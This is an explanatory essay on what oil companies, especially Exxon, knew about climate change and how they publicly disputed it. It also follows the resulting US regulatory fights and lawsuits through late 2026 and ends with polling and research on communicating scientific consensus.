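*Smoke and Fumes*, a report by the advocacy group Center for International Environmental Law, dates the industry's awareness to the late 1950s. But an oil company in 1957 could have known only that some scientists expected warming, because nobody yet knew whether they were right.

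In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, showed the company's management committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then equipped a tanker to measure carbon dioxide at sea and built climate models with university scientists. Shell (1988) reported internally that the best models predicted 1.3–3.3°C of warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and warned that the resulting changes could be the largest in 12,000 years.

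### How accurate Exxon's projections were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked Exxon's forecasts against the temperatures that followed. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 12 that projected both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide behind them: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. These contained 16 projections, of which 12 came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic co-authors. The other four came from outside research that Exxon's scientists had passed on to managers.

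The simplest test compares projected and observed warming per decade. But a forecaster can understand the climate perfectly and still be wrong about how much coal and oil people will burn. Supran and colleagues therefore also compared the warming with the extra heating that caused it:

warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in heating)

Suppose a scientist predicted 1.6 watts per square metre of extra heating and 0.8°C of warming, but the actual figures were 1.2 watts and 0.6°C. The temperature forecast was too high. But doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre, so both pairs of figures imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling. The error was therefore in the emissions forecast, not the physics.

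Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if its difference from the observations could be zero within the margin of error (95% confidence). Some of the 16 projections were high and low versions of the same forecast, so they also counted the 12 separate sets:

| Test | All 16 projections | 12 separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 accurate (63%) | 10 accurate (83%) |
| Warming relative to heating | 12 accurate (75%) | 9 accurate (75%) |

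The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C.

A forecast with wide margins of error passes this kind of test easily, because the margins are likely to include the truth. The researchers also calculated a "skill score", which measures how much smaller a projection's errors were than those of a forecast of no warming. Exxon's projections scored 67% on average, so their errors were about a third as large as that forecast's. Independent projections scored 69%. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, did poorly because it predicted too much warming.

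The company's scientists were also right about when the warming would become detectable. Eleven of their documents from 1979 to 1985 estimated when it would stand out from natural variation, with a median of 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on the climate in 1995.

Supran and Oreskes were not neutral. Both had given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, a critic of Exxon, helped fund the study. But the documents and temperature records are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

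### Exxon's answer

ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, has answered that its critics quote it selectively and out of context, and that they present an honest internal debate as a plot to mislead the public. This defense has some merit. Exxon's scientists published much of their work in journals. Before the merger, most of the advertisements that questioned climate science came from Mobil, while the internal research came from Exxon. And although Exxon knew "as much as" other scientists in 1982, the warming they predicted was still a forecast that nobody had confirmed.

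The answer is much less convincing about the company's later public statements. A 1988 Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Lee Raymond, who ran Exxon and then ExxonMobil, said in 1999 that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His own scientists had been building such models for nearly twenty years and had reported margins of error similar to those of independent researchers. In 1997 he had mocked people who predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Only about 14% of the scientific papers on the subject between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling, and Black had told Exxon's managers to expect warming.

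In 2004 ExxonMobil still said that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in recent warming, although the IPCC had by then twice reported a human influence. These statements continued for more than a decade and all erred in the same direction, so missing context is a less likely explanation than it would be for one careless remark.

### The Global Climate Coalition

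Fossil fuel companies did most of their early campaigning through groups with neutral names. Coal and electricity companies, for example, created the Information Council on the Environment. Geoffrey Supran's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee quotes their 1991 plan to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". *The Climate Deception Dossiers* (2015), a Union of Concerned Scientists collection of industry documents, has a chapter on the group and also covers forged letters to members of Congress in support of the coal industry.

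The Global Climate Coalition was larger and lasted longer. Oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations set it up in 1989. Its director told journalists that it existed to coordinate business participation in the "scientific and policy debate" (Shlaes 1994, *Highlights of the GCC Issues and Options Report*).

According to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), tracking the IPCC's work was the largest item in the coalition budgets the center examined, at more than $78,000 in 1996. The money paid for company scientists to attend IPCC meetings, where some industry delegates registered under the names of other business groups. The IPCC invites outside observers and reviewers, so taking part was legitimate, but the different names made one organised group look like several.

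In public, the Global Climate Coalition attacked climate models. Its early-1990s handout *The Challenge to Policymakers* stressed that satellites showed cooling and that most of the past century's warming had come before 1940, when emissions were much lower. Scientists took both points seriously at the time and only later found the errors in the satellite data. The handout is therefore an example of selective sharing, which means publicising only the convenient results from honest studies.

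The coalition received more balanced advice in private. In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil, drafted a primer on climate science for its members. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes his conclusion that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions "is well established and cannot be denied". Bernstein also pointed out real uncertainties. He reviewed the arguments of the best-known sceptics, including Richard Lindzen and Patrick Michaels, and found that they raised interesting questions but did not convincingly challenge the standard view. That month, the coalition cited both men in its year-end bulletin.

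Members of the coalition removed the five pages on sceptics before releasing the primer. Outsiders learned of the draft only because car dealers and manufacturers sued Vermont and California over vehicle emission rules, and the draft came out in discovery. *The New York Times* reported on the draft in 2009, fourteen years after Bernstein wrote it.

### The attack on Ben Santer

Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist at a US government laboratory, was the lead author of the 1995 IPCC chapter that found a discernible human influence on the climate. After governments discussed the report in Madrid that November, he revised the chapter in response to their comments and those of reviewers.

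The coalition compared the October draft with the published version and accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing", a phrase that recalled ethnic cleansing in the recent Bosnian war. According to *Physics Today*, the coalition claimed in a nine-page analysis, distributed to reporters and congressional representatives, that the changes hid or deleted serious doubts about whether humans were responsible. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz made a similar accusation in *The Wall Street Journal*. The charge was still circulating years later, for example in an essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre.

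The critics were right that Santer changed the text after the October draft and cut some sentences about uncertainty. But the IPCC's procedures required authors to take account of comments, and the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider 1997) defended the revision, though Schneider was a climate scientist who had worked with the panel. Later research supported the chapter's conclusion. Months before the coalition attacked Santer, Bernstein had told it that the sceptics' alternatives were unconvincing.

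### The 1998 plan and the Luntz memo

In December 1997 governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which would have required rich countries to limit their emissions. The following April, Joe Walker of the API sent a draft plan to a team that included people from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern Company and several think tanks. The plan, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), said victory would come when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and the media gave "balance" to views that challenged the prevailing one.

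The team proposed to:

- recruit and train five scientists who were new to the public debate, and offer them to reporters
- spend $5 million over at least two years on a "data center" that would act as an alternative to the IPCC
- send materials to schools, as a barrier against future measures like Kyoto
- count the news articles that raised questions about climate science

A poll had encouraged the team. After hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence that humans were causing climate change, 58% of respondents said they were more likely to oppose the treaty.

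Someone leaked the draft, and *The New York Times* reported it within weeks. The draft is good evidence of what the team wanted, but it doesn't establish what anyone did, because the team had not yet secured any money. Some members may have believed what they proposed to say. Walker wrote that most "true climate scientists" thought the science did not support Kyoto, a claim he did not back up. Exxon's representative had less excuse, because his company's scientists had been forecasting human-caused warming for two decades.

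The political consultant Frank Luntz gave the Republican Party similar advice in a memo a few years later. Luntz worked for politicians, so the memo does not show what the oil companies intended. The New Republic's *Reformed Climate Deniers Don't Deserve Redemption* dates it to 2002, while Luntz has dated it to 2001. He cannot have finished it before November 2001, because he mentioned a decision that President George W. Bush made that month.

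Luntz believed voters' views would change if they came to think the science was settled. CorpWatch's *Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy* quotes his advice to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". He also recommended saying "climate change", which sounded less frightening than "global warming". In a passage of the memo that All Our Yesterdays reproduces, he acknowledged, "The scientific debate is closing [against us] but not yet closed." An environmental group obtained the memo and published it in March 2003.

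The Bush administration edited its own reports in similar ways. Philip Cooney, chief of staff of the White House environmental office, had been a lobbyist for the API. The office made at least 294 changes to a plan for federal climate research, and these changes exaggerated the uncertainties or played down the human role.

In 2019 Luntz told a group of senators that he had been wrong in 2001 and asked people to stop using the memo, according to thinc.blog's *Darkness into Light* (2019). In his written statement, *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019), he described a wildfire that had come within a mile of his house.

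### Links with the tobacco campaign

Some people worked on both the tobacco and climate campaigns. Seitz advised R. J. Reynolds on its medical research grants from the late 1970s. He chaired the Marshall Institute when he attacked Santer, and the institute also took part in the 1998 plan. Steve Milloy, another member of Walker's team, ran The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The cigarette companies' papers show that Philip Morris and a public relations firm set up that group in 1993 to dispute the evidence on second-hand smoke.

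Hill and Knowlton designed the cigarette companies' response in 1953 and already had oil companies as clients, but this shared firm is weaker evidence because it does not show that Hill and Knowlton designed the oil companies' response to climate science decades later. Lists of names also need care, since SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)* notes that the involvement of Candace Crandall, who is on Walker's list, was later disputed.

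The claim that the oil companies deliberately copied the tobacco campaign is an inference from these connections and from the similar wording of the memos. It is plausible, and people like Milloy brought their methods with them whether or not anyone told them to. But two industries facing unwelcome science could also have independently decided to stress what scientists didn't yet know.

### Equal space in the newspapers

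The campaigns depended on reporters to quote the sceptics. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often they did so in four leading American newspapers. They took every sixth news story about global warming from 1988 to 2002, 636 in all. Of these, 340 discussed whether humans were causing it:

| How the article treated the human cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 53% |
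| Gave both sides but emphasised the human cause | 35% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised doubt | 6% |
| Presented only the human cause | 6% |

In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human cause of climate change. Balanced articles became common in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptical scientists began to appear regularly in the news. In a later model by Weatherall and colleagues, this kind of reporting slowed the public's learning.

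However, the overall figure covers a period in which the science changed a great deal. In 1990 the IPCC wrote that the warming so far could be largely natural, so a reporter who gave both explanations that year was close to the experts' view. By 2001 the panel thought it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and giving the two explanations equal weight had become misleading. The study also cannot show how much of the balanced coverage was due to the companies, because reporters were trained to quote both sides anyway.

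Newspaper coverage of climate science has since become more accurate. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) analysed 4,856 articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019. It found that most coverage now represented the science correctly, as Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate* reports. Several conservative papers, including Britain's *Daily Mail* and Canada's *National Post*, did significantly worse. Accuracy also dropped in 2010, after someone published emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia.

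### What weakened outright denial

The companies stopped acting together before the newspapers changed their coverage. BP had left the Global Climate Coalition by 1997, and Shell left in 1998. In May 1997 BP's chief executive, John Browne, said the time to consider policy was when a possible link between emissions and warming could not be discounted, not when it was conclusively proven. Ford, General Motors and Texaco left over the next few years. Like Liggett's confession about cigarettes, the departures made it harder for the remaining companies to present doubt as the view of the whole industry. But BP and Shell left much earlier in the climate dispute than Liggett confessed in the smoking dispute, and no settlement required them to leave.

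The coalition shut down in 2002, claiming in its closing statement that it had served its purpose. It had lost its best-known members, but it had also got much of what it wanted when President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Its closure therefore shows that open denial had become embarrassing for large companies, but not that they had lost the political argument.

In September 2015 Inside Climate News began publishing what Exxon's scientists had told their managers in the 1970s and 1980s, and the *Los Angeles Times* followed in October. The reporters used interviews and company papers, many of which were in archives open to researchers. The articles led to the slogan "Exxon knew" and supplied material for later lawsuits.

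Before the articles appeared, ExxonMobil had already said publicly that the risk of human-caused warming was real, and it had supported a carbon tax since 2009. Yet its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, still disparaged the forecasts. In 2015 he said that nobody knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models "simply are not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection implied 1.3°C more warming at the higher level. The articles mainly raised the question of why the company had publicly disputed what its own scientists had told it, and conceding the science would not answer that question.

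### From denial to delay

As denial became less useful, companies and their allies relied more on other arguments against cutting emissions quickly. They said that rapid cuts would cost too much, that it would be better to wait for more research or better technology, and that the responsibility lay with the people who drove cars and heated houses. In the mid-2000s, for example, BP ran advertisements inviting people to calculate their own carbon footprints.

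The companies used both scientific and economic arguments throughout, and the proportion changed gradually. Exxon's 1989 strategy memo had already advised more emphasis on "costs/political realities". In 1998 Walker complained that industry had "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues", and he wanted to attack the science because economic objections made the United States look selfish. Luntz also thought economics was the least persuasive argument with ordinary voters.

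InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, regards arguments for delaying climate action as a continuation of denial, with the same intention. It may be right about the intention, but that does not make the arguments wrong. Fuel taxes take a larger share of poor people's income unless governments return the money. Economists who accept the climate science still disagree about how fast to cut emissions. Most of the carbon dioxide from oil comes from customers burning it, although their choices depend on which cars, power stations and railways are available.

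The Boykoffs' study illustrates how easily people confuse the two kinds of dispute. The Boykoffs also examined coverage of what to do about global warming, and counted articles as biased if they gave equal attention to cautious and urgent policies, as 78% of the relevant articles did. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objected that scientists can establish that people are warming the planet but not that governments must act at once. In a 2008 article, Maxwell Boykoff himself called the seriousness of the threat "a judgment call, worth legitimate debate and discussion".

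An argument about cost or timing can still be part of manufactured doubt if a company misrepresents relevant facts. Between 1982 and 2005, ExxonMobil's scientists produced five studies of how much more carbon people could emit while keeping carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million or warming below 2°C. Their estimates imply a budget of 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon between 2015 and 2100, or about 25 to 70 years of emissions at the 2015 rate. Supran and colleagues found no sign that the company had told investors or customers about this limit. But company scientists had published some of this work, so the company's failure to mention the limit is weaker evidence of deception than Raymond's and Tillerson's claims about the models.

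## 2007–2026: Climate change in the courts, the agencies and the polls

By 2007 open denial had become embarrassing for the large oil companies, but the US government still did not limit greenhouse gases. Massachusetts and other states had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to regulate emissions from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for any air pollutant from vehicles that it judges to contribute to pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in *Eliminating the Foundation*, a 2026 Harvard legal analysis). The EPA, then under President George W. Bush, answered that greenhouse gases were not air pollutants under the act and that, even if they were, the science was too uncertain to justify regulation.

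In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the EPA, holding that greenhouse gases were air pollutants and that the agency had to decide from the science whether they were dangerous. The EPA could no longer cite general doubt as a reason to do nothing. It could decline to decide only if the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgment, and it would have to say so and defend that claim.

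In December 2009, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, threatened the health and welfare of current and future generations. This "endangerment finding" did not itself limit emissions, but it required the agency to set limits for vehicles, and the EPA issued the first in 2010. Industry groups and several states challenged the finding, objecting among other things that the EPA had relied on assessments by bodies such as the IPCC. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld it in 2012, saying that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it approached a scientific question. The first Trump administration weakened the vehicle standards but left the finding in place.

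### The Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the second Trump administration proposed to repeal the finding, and this time it offered scientific arguments as well as legal ones. Many of the scientific arguments came from a draft report that the Energy Department published on the same day. Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former head of a fracking company, had chosen its five authors: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five were well-known critics of mainstream climate science or of the policies based on it.

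The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. They also thought that warming would do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that cuts in American emissions would have an undetectably small effect on the climate.

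More than 85 climate scientists responded in September with a joint review of over 400 pages, which accused the five of citing evidence selectively and misrepresenting it. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, published a separate, self-funded assessment the same month. They concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. They called the evidence that greenhouse gases harm Americans "beyond scientific dispute".

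Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had meanwhile sued over how the department set up the panel. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires outside groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and be fairly balanced. The department disbanded the panel in September 2025, and in January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law.

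The ruling did not address whether the five were right about the climate. The balance requirement addresses a problem that arises even when everyone on a panel is sincere. As in industrial selection, Wright did not need to change any scientist's mind, because he could pick five people from the small minority who already disagreed with the consensus.

### The repeal of February 2026

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. By then it had dropped most of its scientific case for repeal and said it was not relying on the Energy Department's report. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes the final rationale as primarily legal. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act does not let it set vehicle standards to address global climate change.

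It cited two recent Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls these arguments weak. The criticism carries some weight because its author sympathises with the agency's reading of the act and once wrote a brief defending it. He objects that the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007, when it said it had "little trouble concluding" that the act covered greenhouse gases from vehicles. *Loper Bright* expressly left the results of earlier cases in place. The current justices could overrule the 2007 decision, but the court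 seldom reverses its interpretation of a statute, since Congress can amend the law if the court misreads it.

The EPA also argued that regulating vehicles was futile because it would barely affect the global climate. According to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*, environmental groups objected that the agency had relied on modelling and arguments that the public never had a chance to comment on. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, when it was deciding whether Massachusetts had the right to sue. American transport then produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and the court said that governments do not usually solve massive problems all at once. Nearly every source of emissions is small compared with the world total, so the futility argument would apply to regulating almost any of them.

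A legal rationale spared the EPA from defending the Energy Department's report in court against the National Academies, and it could also make the repeal last longer. A later administration could have reversed a repeal based on science by reviewing the evidence, but if the courts agree that the act gives the EPA no such power, restoring the finding would take a new law from Congress.

Seventeen health and environmental organisations challenged the repeal on 18 February 2026, and a coalition led by state attorneys general followed in March. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., is hearing the challenges together. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026), a group of young people asked the court to suspend the repeal while it considered the case, and other challengers asked it to wait until the EPA had answered their requests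 to reconsider. The court refused both groups on 5 October and gave the parties 30 days to propose a schedule for written arguments. Its refusal to suspend the repeal is weak evidence of who will win, because the test for such an order is strict. The case was still pending in late November, so the vehicle standards are likely to remain repealed well into 2027.

The agency has also repealed limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* (Setty, 2026) reports that a coalition led by New York challenged the repeal in the same court on 1 October.

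### Why climate damages are harder to win

States and cities have also sued the oil companies directly. The early lawsuits relied on federal common law, the rules that federal judges develop where Congress has not legislated. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked such suits, holding that judges could not set their own limits on emissions because Congress had given that job to the EPA. Since 2017, plaintiffs have instead sued in state courts under state law, usually claiming that the companies misled the public about their products. By 2026, nine states and dozens of local governments had done so, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*.

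The plaintiffs took much of this approach from the tobacco cases. Like Mississippi in 1994, they seek to recover their own costs, such as road repairs and flood protection, and they rely on what the companies knew. The companies' main defence has not been to dispute the cause of the warming. At a hearing in San Francisco in 2018, Chevron's lawyer told the judge that his client accepted the IPCC's conclusions about that cause.

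But an oil company's conduct is harder to connect to a city's losses. Mississippi could point to patients in its own hospitals who had smoked cigarettes made by a handful of companies. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne released in China harms Colorado as much as a tonne released in Denver. And the companies' customers, including the suing cities, release most of the gas when they burn the fuel.

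In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede attributed about 3% of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to ExxonMobil and its predecessors, counting the fuel their customers burned. If the company had to pay 3% of a city's $100 million in losses, it would owe $3 million. A claim based on deception is narrower because it covers only the fuel that people would not have burned if they had known the truth. If that was one barrel in every twenty the company sold, its share would be 0.15%, or $150,000. Nobody knows whether one in twenty is close to the real figure, and if ExxonMobil had sold less oil, other producers might have sold more.

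Plaintiffs can partly avoid this problem by alleging a conspiracy, as Boulder, Colorado, has done, because members of a conspiracy can be liable for what the others did. They must then prove that the companies acted together, as the Justice Department did against the cigarette makers.

The third difficulty is preemption. Federal labelling laws blocked some smokers' claims but allowed claims of fraud. The oil companies argue that federal law bars all state claims about emissions that cross state borders. They have raised this defence at the start of most cases, so few plaintiffs have reached discovery.

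### New York's loss to Exxon

New York's attorney general took ExxonMobil to trial in 2019 over its statements to investors. The state alleged that the company had told shareholders it planned for a high future cost of carbon dioxide emissions while using lower figures internally. ExxonMobil replied that it used one set of figures to forecast oil demand and another to estimate the costs of particular projects.

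Judge Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil in December 2019. He found that the state had not proved that any statement would have misled a reasonable investor, and noted that the state had called no investor who claimed to have been misled. He also wrote that the case was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that ExxonMobil did not dispute that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. The company's campaign against climate science was not on trial, so the ruling does not show how a court would judge it.

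### The split among state courts

State courts have disagreed about whether claims for climate damage can proceed. In 2023, Hawaii's supreme court allowed Honolulu's lawsuit to continue, and the US Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Colorado's supreme court did the same for Boulder in May 2025. State judges dismissed similar cases brought by Annapolis in Maryland, Charleston in South Carolina, and the state of New Jersey, ruling that federal law preempted them. Honolulu's case has gone furthest, and the trial judge has refused the companies' request to decide it without a trial.

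Federal courts have mostly been less receptive to climate lawsuits. In 2021 an appeals court threw out New York City's claims against five oil companies, ruling that federal law governs lawsuits over global emissions. As of late November 2026, no American court has ordered an oil company to pay for damage caused by climate change.

### Suncor v. Boulder

The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear an appeal by ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor against the Colorado ruling. The city and county of Boulder had sued the companies in 2018 for the past and future costs of coping with climate change, including damaged infrastructure and harm to public health (Reuters, *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid*, 2026). The companies deny wrongdoing. The Supreme Court's decision could decide the fate of more than two dozen similar claims (Kusnetz, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark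 Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, 2026).

The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*, the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, said that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act both rule out state claims over emissions from other states and countries. He warned that if Boulder could sue, so could 90,000 other local governments, and their juries would set national and international energy policy. The Trump administration supported the companies.

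Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that states have always been able to compensate people for injuries within their borders, even when someone elsewhere caused them. He said Boulder was suing over deceptive marketing, which the Clean Air Act does not regulate, and that the companies could keep selling as much oil as properly informed customers wanted to buy. If state lawsuits became unreasonable, he said, Congress could pass a law to stop them.

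The outcome may depend on which of these descriptions the justices accept. In 1987 the court held that people in Vermont could sue a paper mill across Lake Champlain under the law of New York, where the pollution started, but not under the law of Vermont, where it did the harm. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* notes that the companies want the court to treat Colorado like Vermont, as the affected state. Their argument is strong if the case is about pollution, but the precedent fits much less well if it is about deceiving people in Colorado.

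Justice Brett Kavanaugh seemed to favour the companies and said several times that the court had treated interstate pollution as a federal matter since 1972. Justice Elena Kagan compared Boulder's lawsuit to the states' earlier cases against tobacco and opioid companies and said, "This is chapter three." Chief Justice John Roberts worried about lawsuits from every state, but he wondered how this one differed from others with nationwide effects that the court had allowed. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reports that the justices seemed reluctant to say the Constitution forbids such lawsuits, though they doubted whether the lawsuits could succeed.

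Two things could prevent a clear answer. The Supreme Court can normally review only final judgments of state courts, and Boulder's case has not yet gone to trial, so the justices may decide that they cannot hear the appeal yet. They could also split 4–4, because Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from the case without giving a reason. The Colorado ruling would then stand and Boulder could continue its case, but the tie would set no precedent, so courts in other states could go on disagreeing.

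CBS News expects a decision by the summer of 2027, and none had come by 20 November (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*). Some judges are waiting for it, including in New Jersey, where a court has paused the state's appeal, but others are not. A ruling in Washington State allowed two tribes to pursue their claims, and in November oil companies were trying to appeal it (Riley, 2026, *Oil Giants Fight For Quick Appeal Of Tribal Climate Suit Order*).

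The repeal of the endangerment finding may complicate the companies' defence. They argue that the Clean Air Act displaces state law on emissions, while the EPA now says that the act gives it no power to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change. Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* reports that some commentators think this gives states more room to act. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because federal law could bar states from regulating something that Congress has chosen not to regulate. But together they would leave neither the federal government nor the states in charge of a problem that the Supreme Court said in 2011 Congress had given to the EPA.

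### New York's climate superfund

New York tried to avoid having to prove deception and causation in court. Its Climate Change Superfund Act of December 2024 would have charged the largest fossil fuel companies a total of $75 billion over 25 years, to pay for improvements such as better drainage and stronger roads. The act covered companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions between 2000 and 2024 and charged each in proportion to its share, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*. A company with a tenth of the counted emissions would have owed $7.5 billion, or $300 million a year, regardless of what it had known or said about the climate.

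Two federal judges struck down New York's law within four weeks. On 31 August 2026 Brenda Sannes ruled for 22 Republican-led states and several industry groups, and on 23 September P. Kevin Castel ruled for the federal government and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. New York argued that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating future ones. Castel answered that making producers pay for worldwide emissions amounts to regulating those emissions. Sannes also held that the repeal of the endangerment finding made no difference, because Congress had left it to the EPA to decide whether to regulate at all.

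Both judges relied on the 2021 decision against New York City. Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026) quotes Patrick Parenteau, a law professor in Vermont, who thinks Sannes was wrong to feel bound by that decision. New York filed appeals in both cases on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). Vermont's similar law remains in force while a court considers a challenge to it.

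None of these rulings rejected climate science. Sannes called climate change "a uniquely international problem", and the judges blocked New York partly because they thought the problem was too large for one state.

### Courts outside the United States

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, held unanimously in an advisory opinion that countries have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The judges said a country might break this duty by failing to control its fossil fuel production or consumption, by licensing exploration or by subsidising the industry. It might then owe compensation if the harm could be traced to it with enough certainty.

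The judges treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science, and the participating governments largely agreed. The judges also rejected the idea that a country escapes responsibility because many others contributed to the same harm. But the opinion is not binding, and it concerns the duties of governments, so it cannot by itself require an oil company to pay compensation.

A German case came closer to that question. A Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the power company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, the same share of the world's industrial emissions that he estimated RWE had produced. In May 2025 an appeals court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable in this way, but it dismissed his claim because it considered a flood unlikely to reach his house.

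### What Americans believe

Americans agree much less on whether humans are causing climate change than they did by the late 1970s on whether smoking causes lung cancer. Since 2001, Gallup has asked whether the past century's rise in temperature is due more to human activities or to natural changes. The share choosing human activities fell from 61% in 2001 to 50% in 2010, then rose to 68% in 2017. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities ask people what is causing global warming, assuming it is happening. The share answering that it is mostly human activities followed a similar path, from 57% in 2008 to 47% in early 2010, 62% in late 2018 and 60% in late 2024.

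The low point in the polls came after a recession and the publication of emails stolen from the University of East Anglia, though polls alone can't show how much either mattered. Over the longer period the total has hardly changed, while the scientific conclusion has strengthened from "likely" to "unequivocal".

The national figures don't show the growing gap between the parties. In 2001 the share of people telling Gallup that human activities were the main cause of warming was about 17 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. By 2018 the gap was 54 points (89% to 35%). Both parties had access to the same scientific reports, so the growing gap probably has more to do with which politicians and news sources people trust.

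The result also depends heavily on the question:

| Survey | What respondents accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2019 | Human activity contributes a great deal or some to climate change | 79% |
| Yale and George Mason, late 2024 | Global warming, if it is happening, is mostly due to human activities | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | Human activity is the main reason the Earth is warming (people could also answer "not sure") | 46% |

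Gallup asked whether cigarettes are "one of the causes" of lung cancer, which is closest to the most lenient of these. By that standard, Americans in 2019 accepted a human role in climate change about as widely as they accepted the danger of smoking in 1977. But the oil companies and their allies had mainly disputed how much of the warming people caused, and on that question there is only a small majority or none.

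Unusually few Americans think human activity is the main cause of climate change, though the share is also low in Norway, another large oil producer. When YouGov polled 28 countries in 2019, 38% of Americans said that the climate was changing and that human activity was mainly responsible, compared with 35% of people in Norway, 51% in Britain and 69% in Spain.

### Telling people that scientists agree

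Many people underestimate how far climate scientists agree, so correcting this mistake might help close the gap. Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). They recruited 10,527 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another read the same message plus the claim that 88% of climate scientists consider it a crisis, and a control group read neither.

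The researchers expressed the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers:

*d* = (average with message − average without message) / standard deviation

The 97% message improved people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the control group to ahead of about 68% of its members. People's own beliefs about climate change shifted by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move the same person ahead of 52% to 54% of the group. Worry increased by about 0.05, which could have been chance, and support for public action did not directly increase. Adding to the message that scientists saw a crisis made no further difference.

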